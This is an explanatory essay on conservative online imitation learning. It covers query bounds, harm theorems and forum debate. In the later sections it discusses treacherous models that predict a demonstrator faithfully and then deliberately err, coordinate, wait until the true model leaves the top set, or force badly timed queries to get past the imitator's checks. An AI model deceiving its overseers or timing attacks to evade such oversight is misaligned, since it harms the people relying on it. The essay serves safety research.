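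### Could the bound be lower?

Cohen and colleagues suggest that designers could improve matters by letting the demonstrator choose every action for the first N steps, then using the posterior weights at that point as the prior in Theorem 1. If half the models confidently predict one action and half another, a single answer nearly doubles the true model's weight. If a large share of the remaining models mispredicts each answer, the true model's weight grows exponentially. The method fails in cases like the example with the sequence of 1s, where each answer rules out only one model, so the true model's weight hardly changes for a long time.

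Even where this training works, the theorem remains weak. If the training brings the true model's weight in the travel agency almost to 1, and the designers then raise α to 0.001, the formula still gives an s of about 6 × 10¹¹, or about 19 million times the length of the test. So a larger w helps a great deal, but a useful bound for runs of ordinary length would also need a better dependence on α.

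In the comments on the forum post, one of the paper's authors argued that the bad cases are unlikely in practice, at least at first. If the imitator first observes a paragraph of ordinary text, probably at least half of the models with more weight than the true one would have predicted something else. As long as each answer eliminates that large a share, the number of answers needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. Another commenter replied that if the real hope rests on this argument, the theorem about queries is less helpful and the argument needs its own proof. The author agreed, but thought it might be hard to do more than state the claim as an extra assumption.

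No later paper appears to have tightened Theorem 1. Some later work limits queries in worlds that never restart, but under different assumptions. Plaut and colleagues require the agent's performance to approach the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks goes to zero. Their agent starts with no prior knowledge, so the bound can't depend on the prior weight of a true model. Instead, the agent must judge how similar its situation is to earlier ones. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) sets the same target for an agent that never observes how well it is doing and can learn only from its mentor. The paper assumes "local generalization", meaning that what the mentor does in one situation gives information about similar situations.

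Both papers call for the number of queries to grow more slowly than time. The conservative imitator already meets that condition, since t^(2/3) divided by t goes to zero. Its problem is that s is so large that any guarantee begins only long after the imitator in the travel agency had almost stopped asking.

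## How does asking limit what the imitator does on its own?

An imitator that always asked the demonstrator what to do would match her perfectly but save her no work. Theorem 1 limits the number of queries, but an imitator that never asked would satisfy it without resembling her at all. Cohen and colleagues therefore prove four more theorems, which compare the imitator's behaviour with the demonstrator's. The first shows that the true model of the demonstrator probably stays in the top set, and the other three apply only as long as it does.

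### Keeping the true model in the top set

By Theorem 2, the true model is in the top set on every step with probability at least 1 − α/w, where α is the caution parameter and w is the true model's prior weight. In the travel-agency test, α/w is 10⁻¹⁴ × 531,441, or about 5 × 10⁻⁹, so the chance that the true model ever drops out is at most about one in 190 million.

The proof tracks 1/W, the inverse of the true model's posterior weight. It starts at 1/w and becomes large if the true model's weight gets close to zero. In the refund example, models A, B and C have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose A is true, so 1/W starts at 1.667. If the representative pays the refund, A's weight rises to 0.737 and the inverse falls to 1.357. If she offers a credit, the inverse rises to 2, and if she forwards the request, it rises to 3.167. The probabilities of these actions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the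 average inverse after her answer is 0.95 + 0.4 + 0.317 = 1.667, the same as before she answered.

The inverse weight is 1/W before the demonstrator acts, and its average afterwards is never higher. Let d(a) be her probability of choosing action a, and m(a) the weighted average of all the models' probabilities for it. After she chooses a, the inverse weight is m(a)/(W × d(a)). She chooses a with probability d(a), which cancels the d(a) in the denominator, so a contributes m(a)/W to the average. The values of m(a) sum to 1, so the contributions sum to 1/W. If she would never take some actions, their contributions are missing and the average falls. For example, if C is true, she is certain to forward the request, and the inverse drops from 10 to 1.9.

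A quantity that can't go below zero and doesn't rise on average is unlikely ever to become very large. For example, a gambler who starts with $10, plays only fair games and can't borrow has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $1,000. If her chance were higher, she could stop at $1,000 and have more than $10 on average. The general form of this rule is called Ville's inequality. The inverse weight starts at 1/w, so its chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α/w. Until it does, the true model's weight is above α, which keeps the model in the top set because the weights in the entry test never add up to more than 1.

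The argument works for any environment, any number of steps and any set of rival models, but it doesn't show that the true model's weight approaches 1. Bengio and colleagues prove that the weight does approach 1 when the data are independent samples from one fixed source and no two models describe the same source, and they give an example of dependent data where it doesn't. An imitator's data are dependent, and a rival may agree with the true model in every situation that comes up, in which case the demonstrator's answers can't distinguish the two. For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues' limit on the risk of harm likewise relies on the correct theory staying plausible with high probability.

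When α is at least w, Theorem 2 gives no guarantee. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* gave an example with ten billion equally weighted models and an α of 10⁻⁴. Only 10,000 models fit in the top set, and since ties are broken arbitrarily, the true model has about a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. In the example, all the false models predict the demonstrator correctly until she is distracted, then predict an action that kills her. Without the true model, the top set agrees on that action, so the imitator takes it without asking. If α is below 10⁻¹⁰, every model is in the top set, and the imitator asks because the true model predicts a different action. By Theorem 2, an α of 10⁻¹² would keep the chance of the true model ever dropping out of the top set to 1% or less.

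### The limit on each action

While the true model is in the top set, the demonstrator's own probability d(a) is one of the numbers from which the imitator takes the minimum. The probability p(a) that the imitator takes the action unaided is therefore never more than d(a). Adding the chance that it asks and the demonstrator chooses a gives

total probability of a = p(a) + θd(a) ≤ (1 + θ) × d(a)

In the refund example with α = 0.2 and A as the true model, θ is 0.2. A credit and a forwarded request each become exactly 1.2 times as likely as they would be if the representative handled every request herself. Paying becomes less likely, because the imitator leaves part of the probability of paying to the representative, who spreads it over all three actions.

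The limit is loosest when the imitator is sure to ask (θ = 1). The demonstrator then chooses the action, so each action has exactly the probability d(a), while the inequality allows up to twice that.

Theorem 3, which states that the imitator converges to the demonstrator, follows almost immediately. Since no p(a) exceeds d(a), the gaps between them add up to 1 minus the sum of the p(a), which is θ. In the example, the whole gap of 0.2 comes from paying. Theorem 1 limits the expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's lifetime to s, so the cubes of the total gap have a finite sum too. If only the runs in which the true model never drops out are counted, the limit is

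s / (1 − α/w)

because these runs make up at least 1 − α/w of the total probability and can't contribute more than s between them. The theorem shares the weaknesses of Theorem 1, so a large gap can still open up late in the imitator's life. When that happens, however, the imitator's chance of asking is exactly as large as the gap.

### When it matters who acted

The company wants its imitator to choose the emails that the representative would have chosen, mainly so that the same things happen afterwards. Theorems 4 and 5 are about those consequences and need an extra assumption, which Cohen and colleagues call fairness. An environment is fair if the probability of each observation depends on the earlier actions and observations, but not on who chose the actions. A demonstrator is fair if her choices don't depend on who chose the earlier actions either.

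Ordinary sales work could break this assumption. A client may respond differently to an email labelled as computer-written. A query may delay the answer until the representative is back at her desk, and the client may notice. She may also lose touch with clients the program has handled for months and answer their questions worse than if she had written to them all along. Another reader pointed out in the comments on the forum post that a user taking an action and an AI taking the same action are physically different events, and that an attack might exploit the difference.

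Theorems 1 to 3 hold without fairness. The history records who chose each action, so a candidate model can describe a representative who gets careless when the imitator interrupts her too often. The imitator can learn to predict her carelessness, but if its queries caused it, events would still differ from those in a world where she had done all the work. Cohen and colleagues remark that it is unclear what imitation accomplishes if the environment treats identical actions differently depending on who chose them.

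### How far events can drift apart

Theorem 4 measures the difference between two worlds, one in which the imitator runs and one in which the demonstrator chooses every action. It applies the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also appears in the proof of Theorem 1, to whole histories. If P(h) is the probability of a history h in the first world and Q(h) its probability in the second, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(h) × ln(P(h)/Q(h)), summed over all histories of t steps

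Suppose someone reads the correspondence without knowing which world it comes from. Each history is evidence for one world or the other, and its strength is the logarithm of P(h)/Q(h). The KL divergence is the average evidence the reader would get in favour of the imitator if the imitator is running. It is zero if the two worlds give every history the same probability.

The order of P and Q matters. Suppose the imitator insults a client in 1% of runs, while the representative would do so in one run in a billion. If this is the only difference, KL(P‖Q) is about 0.15, but KL(Q‖P) is about 0.01 because it averages over the representative's runs, in which the insult almost never happens. If she would never insult anyone, KL(P‖Q) is infinite, while KL(Q‖P) stays near 0.01. KL(P‖Q) therefore penalises things that only the imitator would do much more than things that only the demonstrator would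 do.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, call the direction of the divergence with the trusted policy second the "safety-conscious" one. They contrast it with measures that add up differences in probability, which can stay small even when an action has become millions of times more likely. They also note that an ordinary Bayesian imitator, which averages its models and never asks, can be relied on to make the divergence small only in the other direction, so it may give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take.

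The limit on each action gives the conservative imitator a guarantee in the safer direction. On any step, the ratio between the two worlds' probabilities for an action is at most 1 + θ, so its logarithm is at most ln(1 + θ), which is never more than θ. If the environment is fair, it responds to the same action in the same way in both worlds, so its responses add nothing to the divergence. Adding up the steps gives at most the expected sum of the θs, which by Theorem 1 is no more than s^(1/3) × t^(2/3). Counting only runs in which the true model stays in the top set adds some correction terms, and the result is Theorem 4:

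KL over t steps ≤ s^(1/3) × t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w)

The limit per step shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the imitator becomes distinguishable from the demonstrator more and more slowly, but the total limit keeps growing. A commenter on the forum post asked how much training data would bring the divergence over whole histories down to a chosen small value, and one of the paper's authors replied that no amount of data makes the bound approach zero.

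The numbers for Theorem 4, like those for Theorem 1, are discouraging. Take two actions, a prior weight of 0.1 for the true model and an α of 0.01. These values are far more favourable than a realistic list of models would give. Then s is 2 × 10⁶ × 252, or about 504 million, and the formula limits the divergence over 1,000 steps to about 98,000. But 1 + θ is at most 2, so each step adds at most ln 2, and the divergence can't exceed about 693 anyway. By this arithmetic, Theorem 4 improves on that simple limit only after about 2.8 billion steps.

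### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

A company that hands its correspondence to a program probably worries less about average differences than about particular disasters. Most earlier work on imitation learning assumes that the loss has an upper limit, such as 1 per step. Cohen and colleagues object that people keep the chance of devastating events far below 1%, and that an increase from one in a billion to 1% is much worse than an increase from 1% to 2%. The demonstrator's reason for never letting something happen might be arbitrarily good. Theorem 5 therefore puts no limit on how bad an event can be, and depends only on how unlikely the event would have been if the demonstrator had been acting.

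A bad event here is any set of t-step histories, such as all those in which the company loses its largest client. Let b be the event's probability if the demonstrator chooses every action. Let q be the probability that it happens with the imitator running and the true model never leaving the top set. In a fair setting, the limits on single actions multiply, so no such history can become more than

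(1 + θ₀) × (1 + θ₁) × … × (1 + θₜ₋₁)

times as likely as under the demonstrator. This product is at most e raised to the sum of the θs. If the designers somehow knew that the sum would never exceed 10, no event could become more than about 22,000 times as likely, and a one-in-a-billion disaster would stay below about one in 45,000.

Theorem 1 doesn't give them such knowledge, because it limits the queries only on average over all runs. The bad event might happen in exactly those few runs in which the imitator asks for an unusually long time. If these runs have a total probability of q, their sums of θ³ can average as much as s/q without breaking Theorem 1. The same step from cubes to plain sums as before then limits the average sum of the θs in these runs to t^(2/3) × (s/q)^(1/3), and it follows that

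b ≥ q × e^(−(t²s/q)^(1/3))

Theorem 5 is this inequality solved for q. When b is extremely small, it limits q to roughly t²s/(ln(1/b))³. The t² comes from cubing t^(2/3) in the last step. (In an informal sketch of the proof, Cohen and colleagues write that the expected sum of the θs itself grows as t², but their derivation gives t^(2/3).)

As an event becomes less likely under the demonstrator, the limit on its probability under the imitator goes to zero, but extremely slowly. To make the limit eight times smaller, ln(1/b) has to double, as it does when the event's probability under the demonstrator falls from 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

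### The harm bound in numbers

Cohen and colleagues don't work through an example of Theorem 5, but we can use the same favourable values as above: two actions, w = 0.1, α = 0.01 and 1,000 steps. Suppose the designers want to limit q, the chance of a bad event while the true model is in the top set, to 1%. Then t²s/q is about 5 × 10¹⁶, and its cube root is about 369,000. The demonstrator's probability of causing the event must be below 0.01 × e^(−369,000), or about 10^(−160,000). Even to guarantee that q is below 100%, the demonstrator's probability must be around 10^(−35,000).

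No one could establish that a human's chance of making a particular mistake is that small. If a representative had an independent one in ten chance of making the mistake on each of 1,000 emails, her chance of making it on all of them would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is still far too large for Theorem 5 to apply.

A cruder argument gives a better bound. Since θ is never more than 1, each factor in the product is at most 2, so a bad event can become at most 2ᵗ times as likely. For 1,000 steps, that is a factor of about 10³⁰¹, so to hold q to 1%, the demonstrator's probability of the bad event must be at most about 10⁻³⁰³. The table gives the probability that each argument requires for the same 1% limit.

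| Steps | Theorem 5 | Factor of 2 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^(−160,000) | 10^(−303) |
| 1 million | 10^(−16 million) | 10^(−301,000) |
| 1 billion | 10^(−1.6 billion) | 10^(−301 million) |
| 1 trillion | 10^(−160 billion) | 10^(−301 billion) |

Theorem 5 becomes better than the cruder argument only after about 150 billion steps, when both require a probability of around 10^(−46 billion). But the cruder argument is useful for short tasks. Over 20 steps, its factor is about a million, so a one-in-a-billion disaster has at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening while the true model stays in the top set.

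These figures are what Cohen and colleagues can prove, and the imitator may well behave much better. In the travel agency, the θs added up to about 487 on average. A run with that total would have a product between 2⁴⁸⁷ and e⁴⁸⁷ (about 10¹⁴⁶ to 10²¹²), yet no client quit in 20 runs. The product is calculated as if a history got the largest possible boost on every step, which is impossible for most events because boosting some actions takes probability away from others.

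A commenter on the forum post asked for a much stronger guarantee, in which the chance of a catastrophe is at most 1 + ε times the demonstrator's, for some small ε. The commenter expected the number of queries to grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. One of the paper's authors thought the approach could provide this guarantee, but had not proved it for any ε. He was 75% confident that the fault lay in the proof technique and not in the algorithm.

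### If the true model drops out

The probability q covers only runs in which the true model never leaves the top set. In the remaining runs, the theorems guarantee nothing, so a safe estimate has to assume that every one of them ends in the bad event. The full limit is

probability of the bad event ≤ q + α/w

With w = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the second term is 10%, so even if the designers hold q to 1%, the total bound on the event's probability is 11%. They could bring the total down to 1% by setting α to 0.0005, which leaves 0.5% for each term. But this also raises s, and Theorem 5 then requires a demonstrator probability of about 10^(−4 million) for 1,000 steps. The cruder argument still requires only about 10⁻³⁰³, because its factor of 2 per step doesn't depend on α. Designers who rely on that argument can lower α as far as they like, and the only drawback is more queries.

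When the true model is outside the top set, the imitator can do things on its own that the demonstrator would never do. In the refund example, suppose that C is true, so the representative forwards every request. If α is 0.2, C starts outside the top set, and the imitator at first pays half of all refunds on its own, although the representative would never pay one. If α is 0.05, C is in the top set, so the imitator never pays a refund. It either forwards the request or asks the representative, who forwards it.

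This last guarantee doesn't depend on the enormous numbers. If the true model is in the top set and the demonstrator would never take an action, then (1 + θ) × d(a) is zero for any θ, so the imitator never takes it on its own. In a fair setting, the same is true of whole sequences. Suppose the representative sometimes promises a client exclusive rights, but would never promise the same rights to a second client. Either email might be harmless on its own, but her policy depends on the whole history, and once that history includes the first promise, the true model gives the second a probability of 0. The imitator can't make the second promise unaided, and if it asks her, she won't make it either.

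## How many queries does caution cost, and can hostile models raise the number?

By lowering the caution parameter α, designers can make the chance that the true model ever leaves the top set as small as they like. Theorem 2 limits this chance to α/w, so cutting α tenfold makes the limit ten times smaller. It also multiplies s, the limit on the lifetime sum of cubed query probabilities, by a thousand. The table shows this for two actions and a true model with a prior weight of 0.1.

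| α | Chance of losing the true model, at most | s | Steps until Theorem 1 guarantees an average query rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 5 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.001 | 1% | 5 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁷ |

For a run of fixed length, the bound on the number of queries rises tenfold with each row. The actual number depends on how often the wrong models make errors. In the travel agency, they lose weight steadily as the answers come in, so a much lower α adds only a few queries. But a model that makes only one error keeps its weight until that error. Since the top set has room for up to 1/α models, cutting α tenfold can admit ten times as many such models, and each may require a separate query.

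### The price of never being wrong

To see whether a better algorithm could make fewer queries, it is easiest to assume that neither the demonstrator nor the models ever act at random. Suppose also that there are N models with equal weights, and α is below 1/N. The imitator then asks the demonstrator whenever the models that have made no mistakes disagree, and otherwise acts alone. Each answer eliminates at least one model, so the imitator asks at most N − 1 times.

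Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) call this the enumeration algorithm in *Knows What It Knows*. In their framework, the learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know" and then see the right answer. A single wrong answer fails the whole run. The guarantees hold even if the questions come in the worst possible order, so they still hold when the learner's actions influence what it encounters next. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes the framework as putting an infinite penalty on a wrong answer and a finite penalty on a refusal.

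Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with 20 regular patrons. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other patron is there to keep the peace. The learner has to predict from the guest list whether a fight will break out. There are over a million possible guest lists, and a learner that memorised them might have to refuse once on each. But there are only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to assign the two roles, so the enumeration algorithm refuses at most 379 times.

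In some problems the imitator has to ask N − 1 times. Suppose the sales representative pays every refund up to a fixed limit, which is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 999. The imitator knows this but not the limit, so it has 1,000 models. The clients request $1, then $2, and so on. Each time, exactly one remaining model predicts a refusal, and the imitator has to ask in case that model is right. If the limit is $999, the imitator asks 999 times.

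An imitator that could choose its own questions would start with $500 and find the limit in ten queries. But it can only ask the representative to decide requests that clients have actually made. Another way to save queries is to accept mistakes. Suppose a learner follows the majority of the remaining models and always finds out afterwards whether it was right. Each mistake rules out at least half of those models, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes and never has to ask.

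A learner needs more observations to be confident when outcomes are random. Li and colleagues consider a learner that has to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. To get within ε of the true probability, with at most a δ chance of failure, their method uses ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) tosses. For δ = 0.05, that is 185 tosses if ε is 0.1 and about 18,400 if ε is 0.01. They left open whether there is a general way to adapt a learner designed for deterministic outcomes to random ones.

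### Trading queries for mistakes

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, worked out how many refusals a learner can avoid by making a few mistakes. Suppose it has a million models of a yes-or-no decision and may make one mistake. If at least 1,000 models predict the less popular answer, the learner refuses, and the right answer eliminates at least 1,000 models. Otherwise, it follows the majority. If the majority is wrong, fewer than 1,000 models remain, and the learner can finish with the enumeration algorithm. It therefore refuses at most about 2,000 times. Adjusting the threshold as models are eliminated lowers this limit to √(2N) for N models, or about 1,414 here.

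With N models and k mistakes, the limit is (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)) refusals. For a million models, the limit is 1,000,000 refusals with no mistakes and 2,000 with one.

| Mistakes allowed | Refusals, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,414 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 126 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 19 | 0 |

Allowing the first mistake saves by far the most queries. However, the learner in this problem sees the right answer after every step, even if it didn't ask. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) contrasts this with a learner that gets feedback only when it abstains, which is the imitator's position. If the imitator wrongly pays a refund without asking, nobody tells it what the representative would have done, so the models that predicted the payment keep their weight and the imitator can repeat the mistake.

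A single mistake may also be too many if it loses the company's largest client. A mistake that serious is more likely if something inside a model selects when it happens.

### Models that err on purpose

In 2021, Michael Cohen, who co-wrote *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, presented the algorithm as a defence against treacherous models. A treacherous model predicts the demonstrator well until a wrong prediction would serve some other goal. If the candidate models include every computer program, some will contain programs that plan ahead to reach their own goals. A search for good predictors might select one of these, which is a form of what AI safety researchers call the inner alignment problem.

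In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Rohin Shah gave an example. A model might simulate an alien civilisation whose members work out that they live in a simulation. They predict the demonstrator accurately for a long time, so Bayesian updating favours their model. Then they use a false prediction to influence the world outside the simulation.

No test on past data can distinguish this model from the true one, because until then the two predict equally well. The treacherous model may even have more weight, if its program is shorter and the prior favours short programs. An imitator that followed its highest-weighted model would then carry out the false prediction. But as long as the true model is in the top set, the conservative imitator asks the demonstrator, because the two models disagree. The action she chooses eliminates the treacherous model. As Cohen put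 it, the queries become infrequent but stay "well-timed".

If the demonstrator acts at random, a treacherous model can have some influence without being eliminated. Suppose the representative grants half of all discount requests, and the top set contains the true model and a treacherous one that gives refusal a probability of 1. The lowest probabilities in the set are 0 for granting the request and 0.5 for refusing it, so the imitator refuses with a probability of 0.5 and otherwise asks her. She refuses half the time when asked, so the total probability of a refusal is 0.75 instead of 0.5. The treacherous model can't raise it further, and it loses all its weight the first time she answers a query by granting a discount.

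### One dissenter at a time

The protection still requires queries, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a worst case. There are N equally plausible models and N decisions, any of which could be catastrophic. On each decision, one model disagrees with all the others. The model that disagrees is usually wrong, but on one decision it is the true model, and the action that all the others predict would be a catastrophe. The imitator can't tell in advance which decision this is, so it has to ask on all N.

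Cohen pointed out that wrong dissenters are eliminated along the way, so with 1,000 models the imitator asks 999 times in the worst case, and about 500 times on average if the critical decision is equally likely to be any of them. He still agreed with Christiano's conclusion. Following the majority would have been safe on almost every step of Poland and Hutter's example with the sequence of 1s, but here it leads to the catastrophe. Any algorithm that has to be safe therefore needs these queries unless it knows more about the models.

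With equal weights, N is 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the true model. Christiano guessed that for a realistic model of a human, w is probably below 2^(−10¹⁴). Even the logarithm of 1/w would then be about 10¹⁴, although a single email can rule out far more than half of the remaining weight. He thought a useful theorem would have to use the fact that treacherous models are strange and intuitively rare.

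### Outvoting a small minority

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, responded with the weighted vote described earlier, in which the imitator acts without asking the demonstrator if one action leads by more than a safety margin. The margin, e, is the most total prior weight that treacherous models could have. Kosoy also assumes that the true model has a prior weight of at least d, so the imitator can discard any model with less at the start.

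The queries then come in two phases. While the surviving models have much more weight than e, the imitator asks only when they are split almost evenly, so each answer removes about half of their weight. This can happen about log₂(1/e) times. Once the surviving weight is down to around e, an answer may eliminate just one model. But since each model weighs at least d, only about e/d can be left. The total is roughly

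log₂(1/e) + e/d

With e = 0.01 and d = 0.001, the first phase takes about 7 queries and the second about 10, or about 17 in total. The formula leaves out constant factors, but an exact count for these values gives at most 19. If the imitator asked whenever any model disagreed, it could need 999 queries for 1,000 models with a weight of 0.001 each.

When one action leads the vote by more than e, it would still have won without the treacherous models. The vote is therefore safe if, as Kosoy assumes, any predictor built only from the other models is safe and asking the demonstrator never makes things worse. She considered the first assumption plausible but wanted a formal justification, and said that people should question the second. In another comment she noted that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one came from a different harmless model.

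Christiano accepted that this settles the number of queries for a deterministic demonstrator. For a random one, he expected the second term to become (e/d)², or 100 in the example, because treacherous models could make many small changes to their probabilities instead of one big error. Cohen was less sure that the argument would extend to this case, since probabilities that shrink towards zero can still add up to infinity, and neither offered a proof.

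The algorithm also doesn't help in Christiano's example, because models that would cause a catastrophe have nearly all the weight. With N models, e is almost 1 and e/d is N − 1, so the imitator asks about as often as before.

### Pre-training

The first phase of Kosoy's count resembles the pre-training described earlier, in which Cohen and colleagues raise w by letting the demonstrator choose every action at first. Suppose the true model begins with a weight of about one in a million, and ten answers each double it, bringing it to about one in a thousand. The designers can then raise α a thousandfold without weakening the limit of α/w. Since s depends on α⁻³ and 1/w, it falls by a factor of about 10¹².

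But the true model can lose weight instead if the demonstrator happens to choose actions that favour the wrong models. By the argument behind Theorem 2, the chance that the true model ever falls to a tenth of its initial weight is at most 10%. The designers also can't tell how much weight the true model has gained, because they don't know which model is true. If they overestimate the gain and raise α too far, the true model may drop out of the top set.

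Pre-training can't eliminate a treacherous model that predicts every answer correctly until pre-training ends. Suppose pre-training eliminates all the ordinary wrong models in Kosoy's example. The true model then has 0.001 of the remaining 0.011, or about 9% of the weight, and more training can't increase this share until the treacherous models start to err. In general, pre-training can't raise the true model's weight above d/(d + e) while the treacherous models predict correctly. The ratio e/d therefore limits how much pre-training can improve Theorem 1, just as it limits Kosoy's algorithm.

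### How many treacherous models are there?

Christiano thought that e/d might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If a faithful model of a human takes a trillion bits, he would not be surprised if the shortest treacherous model took 100 fewer. The difference is one part in ten billion, but a prior that halves the weight for every extra bit would give the treacherous model about 10³⁰ times as much weight.

Cohen expected the treacherous model to be longer, because it has to compute what the demonstrator would do and also when and how to deviate. The part that computes the demonstrator's action should therefore be a shorter program on its own. Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. Humans are compressible, so the shortest model of one probably works this way. To rescue Cohen's argument, one would have to show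 that an honest model could compress the human in any way a treacherous model can, with no more code. Christiano said that if this were true, a cautious imitator would be unnecessary, because the designers could use the shortest model that fits the data.

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Abram Demski sides with Christiano on this point, arguing that nobody knows how to prove that treacherous models need longer programs. If the data include the behaviour of people who pursue goals, even an honest model has to describe goals and planning. A treacherous model can reuse that description, so it may need only a short piece of extra code.

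Cohen also argued that the weight of a treacherous model matters less than it seems. A model with 10³⁰ times the weight of the true one still causes only one query, because its first wrong answer eliminates it. But Christiano pointed out that if a treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the true one, adding 100 bits to it in every possible way gives 2¹⁰⁰ programs, none longer than the true model. Cohen accepted this, though he suspected that adding the bits might involve some overhead.

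However, if the extra bits don't change a program's behavior, the resulting copies all err at the same moment, so a single query eliminates them all. The programs would have to err at 2¹⁰⁰ different moments to require 2¹⁰⁰ queries, and a hundred bits are enough to specify that many moments.

A better prior might lower the ratio. In Kosoy and Christiano's discussion, one advantage of treacherous models is that they can describe location more briefly. The true model must describe the world and also where in it the demonstrator's actions appear. The simulated aliens can leave out much of the second description because they need to consider only places worth attacking. Kosoy proposed a prior that gives every model a generous allowance for describing the location, which would remove this advantage. Christiano replied that a prior could be wrong in several other ways, and he feared that an attacker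 would exploit any remaining gap. Kosoy thought most gaps would affect treacherous and true models about equally.

### Would they err at the same time?

Cohen thought that treacherous models would mostly err at the same time, because some moments offer far more influence than others and models with different goals would often choose the same ones. Spreading the errors out would exhaust the demonstrator's patience, which might help the treacherous models that remained, but a model that errs early loses its weight and gets none of that benefit. Cohen compared spreading the errors out to a public good that nobody has a reason to provide. If he is right, each answer eliminates a large share of the treacherous models, and the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of e/d.

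Christiano objected that competent models would not crowd together like this. If the imitator is 99.99% likely to ask at the most valuable moment, a model would do better to attack at a slightly less valuable moment when the imitator probably won't ask. In his rough argument, there are two billion competent treacherous models and the demonstrator will answer a billion queries. Then at some of the two billion best moments for an attack, the chance of a query is at most one half. A model that errs at one of these moments has at least an even chance of succeeding, so the company should expect at least half the harm of the two-billionth-best attack.

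Cohen replied that the imitator asks whenever models in the top set disagree, so a treacherous model in that set triggers a query whenever it errs. For a deterministic demonstrator, this follows from the rule as long as the true model is in the top set. Christiano's argument is stronger if the demonstrator stops answering after a billion queries, or if the designers lose patience and raise α. Cohen said that a treacherous model could gain by waiting only if α later rose. He also measured success by the long-run share of steps that need a query, so he still counted it as a success if a model delayed its attack for long enough.

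Other commenters asked whether the models could coordinate. Evan Hubinger saw no reason why they couldn't. Cohen answered that the models never interact, and that each makes its one error with no way to reward or punish the others. If some models held back for the common good, those that didn't would benefit just as much. A commenter called Ofer suggested that a model might still prefer another treacherous model's success to a tiny chance of its own. Cohen thought this possible but unlikely, because models with unrelated goals would gain little from each other's success.

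Hubinger then described a more dangerous plan, in which the treacherous models imitate the true model perfectly until it drops out of the top set, then all err at once. Cohen replied that the true model never drops out if α is low enough. Theorem 2 supports this up to a failure probability of α/w, since its proof holds however the rival models behave. Models that always agree with the true one also can't gain weight relative to it, because each answer multiplies all their weights by the same factor. Coordination can raise the number of queries, but it can't raise the true model's chance of dropping out above α/w.

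No such proof supports the argument about numbers. Nobody in the discussion could calculate e/d for any realistic list of models, and the claims about when treacherous models would err rest on informal reasoning about what would serve their goals. Christiano also noted that running all the plausible models instead of one could multiply the computation required by e/d, which would be hopeless if that ratio were 2¹⁰⁰. He expected efficient methods for training neural networks to keep only one model most of the time.

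### Asking at the worst moment

Even a few treacherous models can influence when the imitator asks, which Demski considers close to a "deal-breaker". A treacherous model in the top set can force a query at any time by disagreeing, so it could time the query for when the demonstrator is tired or when the delay itself does harm. Demski's deliberately silly example is a self-driving car that asks for help just as it has to swerve to avoid a crash. Christiano wondered whether the same could happen on a larger scale, with many cautious systems all stopping to ask at once.

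A treacherous model that triggers a query loses its weight if the demonstrator's answer proves it wrong, but one badly timed query may be enough to cause harm. Theorem 5 doesn't cover this case, because a delay caused by asking breaks its fairness assumption. Kosoy's assumption that asking is always safe also fails here.

The designers also can't keep the imitator in a safe place until it has finished asking, because they can't compute when its last query will come. A short program can compute an enormous number and then err on exactly that step. The largest number that programs up to a given length can produce this way is related to the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. Queries still become rare in the long run, by Theorem 1, but someone who can answer them has to be available for as long as the imitator runs.

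## What if the true demonstrator is not among the candidates?

The guarantees so far all depend on the prior weight of the true model. If that model isn't on the imitator's list, its prior weight is zero, and the imitator can make a mistake without asking and then repeat it indefinitely.

Suppose a new privacy law lets clients demand that the company delete their records. The sales representative would send any such demand to the legal department, but every model in the top set assigns probability 1 to her replying with the standard support form. The lowest probability for the form is therefore 1, so θ is 0 and the imitator sends the form. Only her own choices change the weights, so the imitator learns nothing from this and would send the form to a thousand such clients without a single query. Someone counting queries could mistake it for an imitator that has finished learning.

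An angry reply from a client might not help. The reply becomes part of the history, and if the imitator's models disagree about how to respond to it, the imitator asks the representative. Her answer is evidence of how she handles angry clients, but every model may still predict the form for the next deletion request.

If a model outside the top set predicts the legal department, lowering α could add it to the set and trigger a query. If no model on the list gives that action any probability, no value of α helps. If the representative gave that answer even once, every weight would be multiplied by 0 and the imitator would have no models left.

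This kind of failure can occur even when the models aren't certain. For example, an imitator of the representative who grants half of all discount requests at random might have only a generous model (0.8) and a strict one (0.2), equally weighted. Each answer changes the ratio of their weights by a factor of 4, in favor of the model that predicted it better. If α is 0.01, a model drops out once it is four answers behind, which takes 16 answers on average. From then on, the imitator grants either 80% or 20% of requests and never asks again. A smaller α delays this mistake but doesn't prevent it. If α is 10⁻¹⁴, a model drops out when it is 24 answers behind, which takes 576 answers on average.

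### Close but not exact

Cohen and colleagues count the need for a true model among the main weaknesses of their results, since any computational model of a demonstrator will differ from the real one. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, they point out that the imitator at least avoids a common difficulty for Bayesian agents. An agent that models the whole world has to model itself, but an imitator can be bigger than the demonstrator it models, though this is a demanding requirement if the demonstrator is human. Limiting the candidates to programs that run in linear time makes the rule computable, but it could also exclude a human demonstrator.

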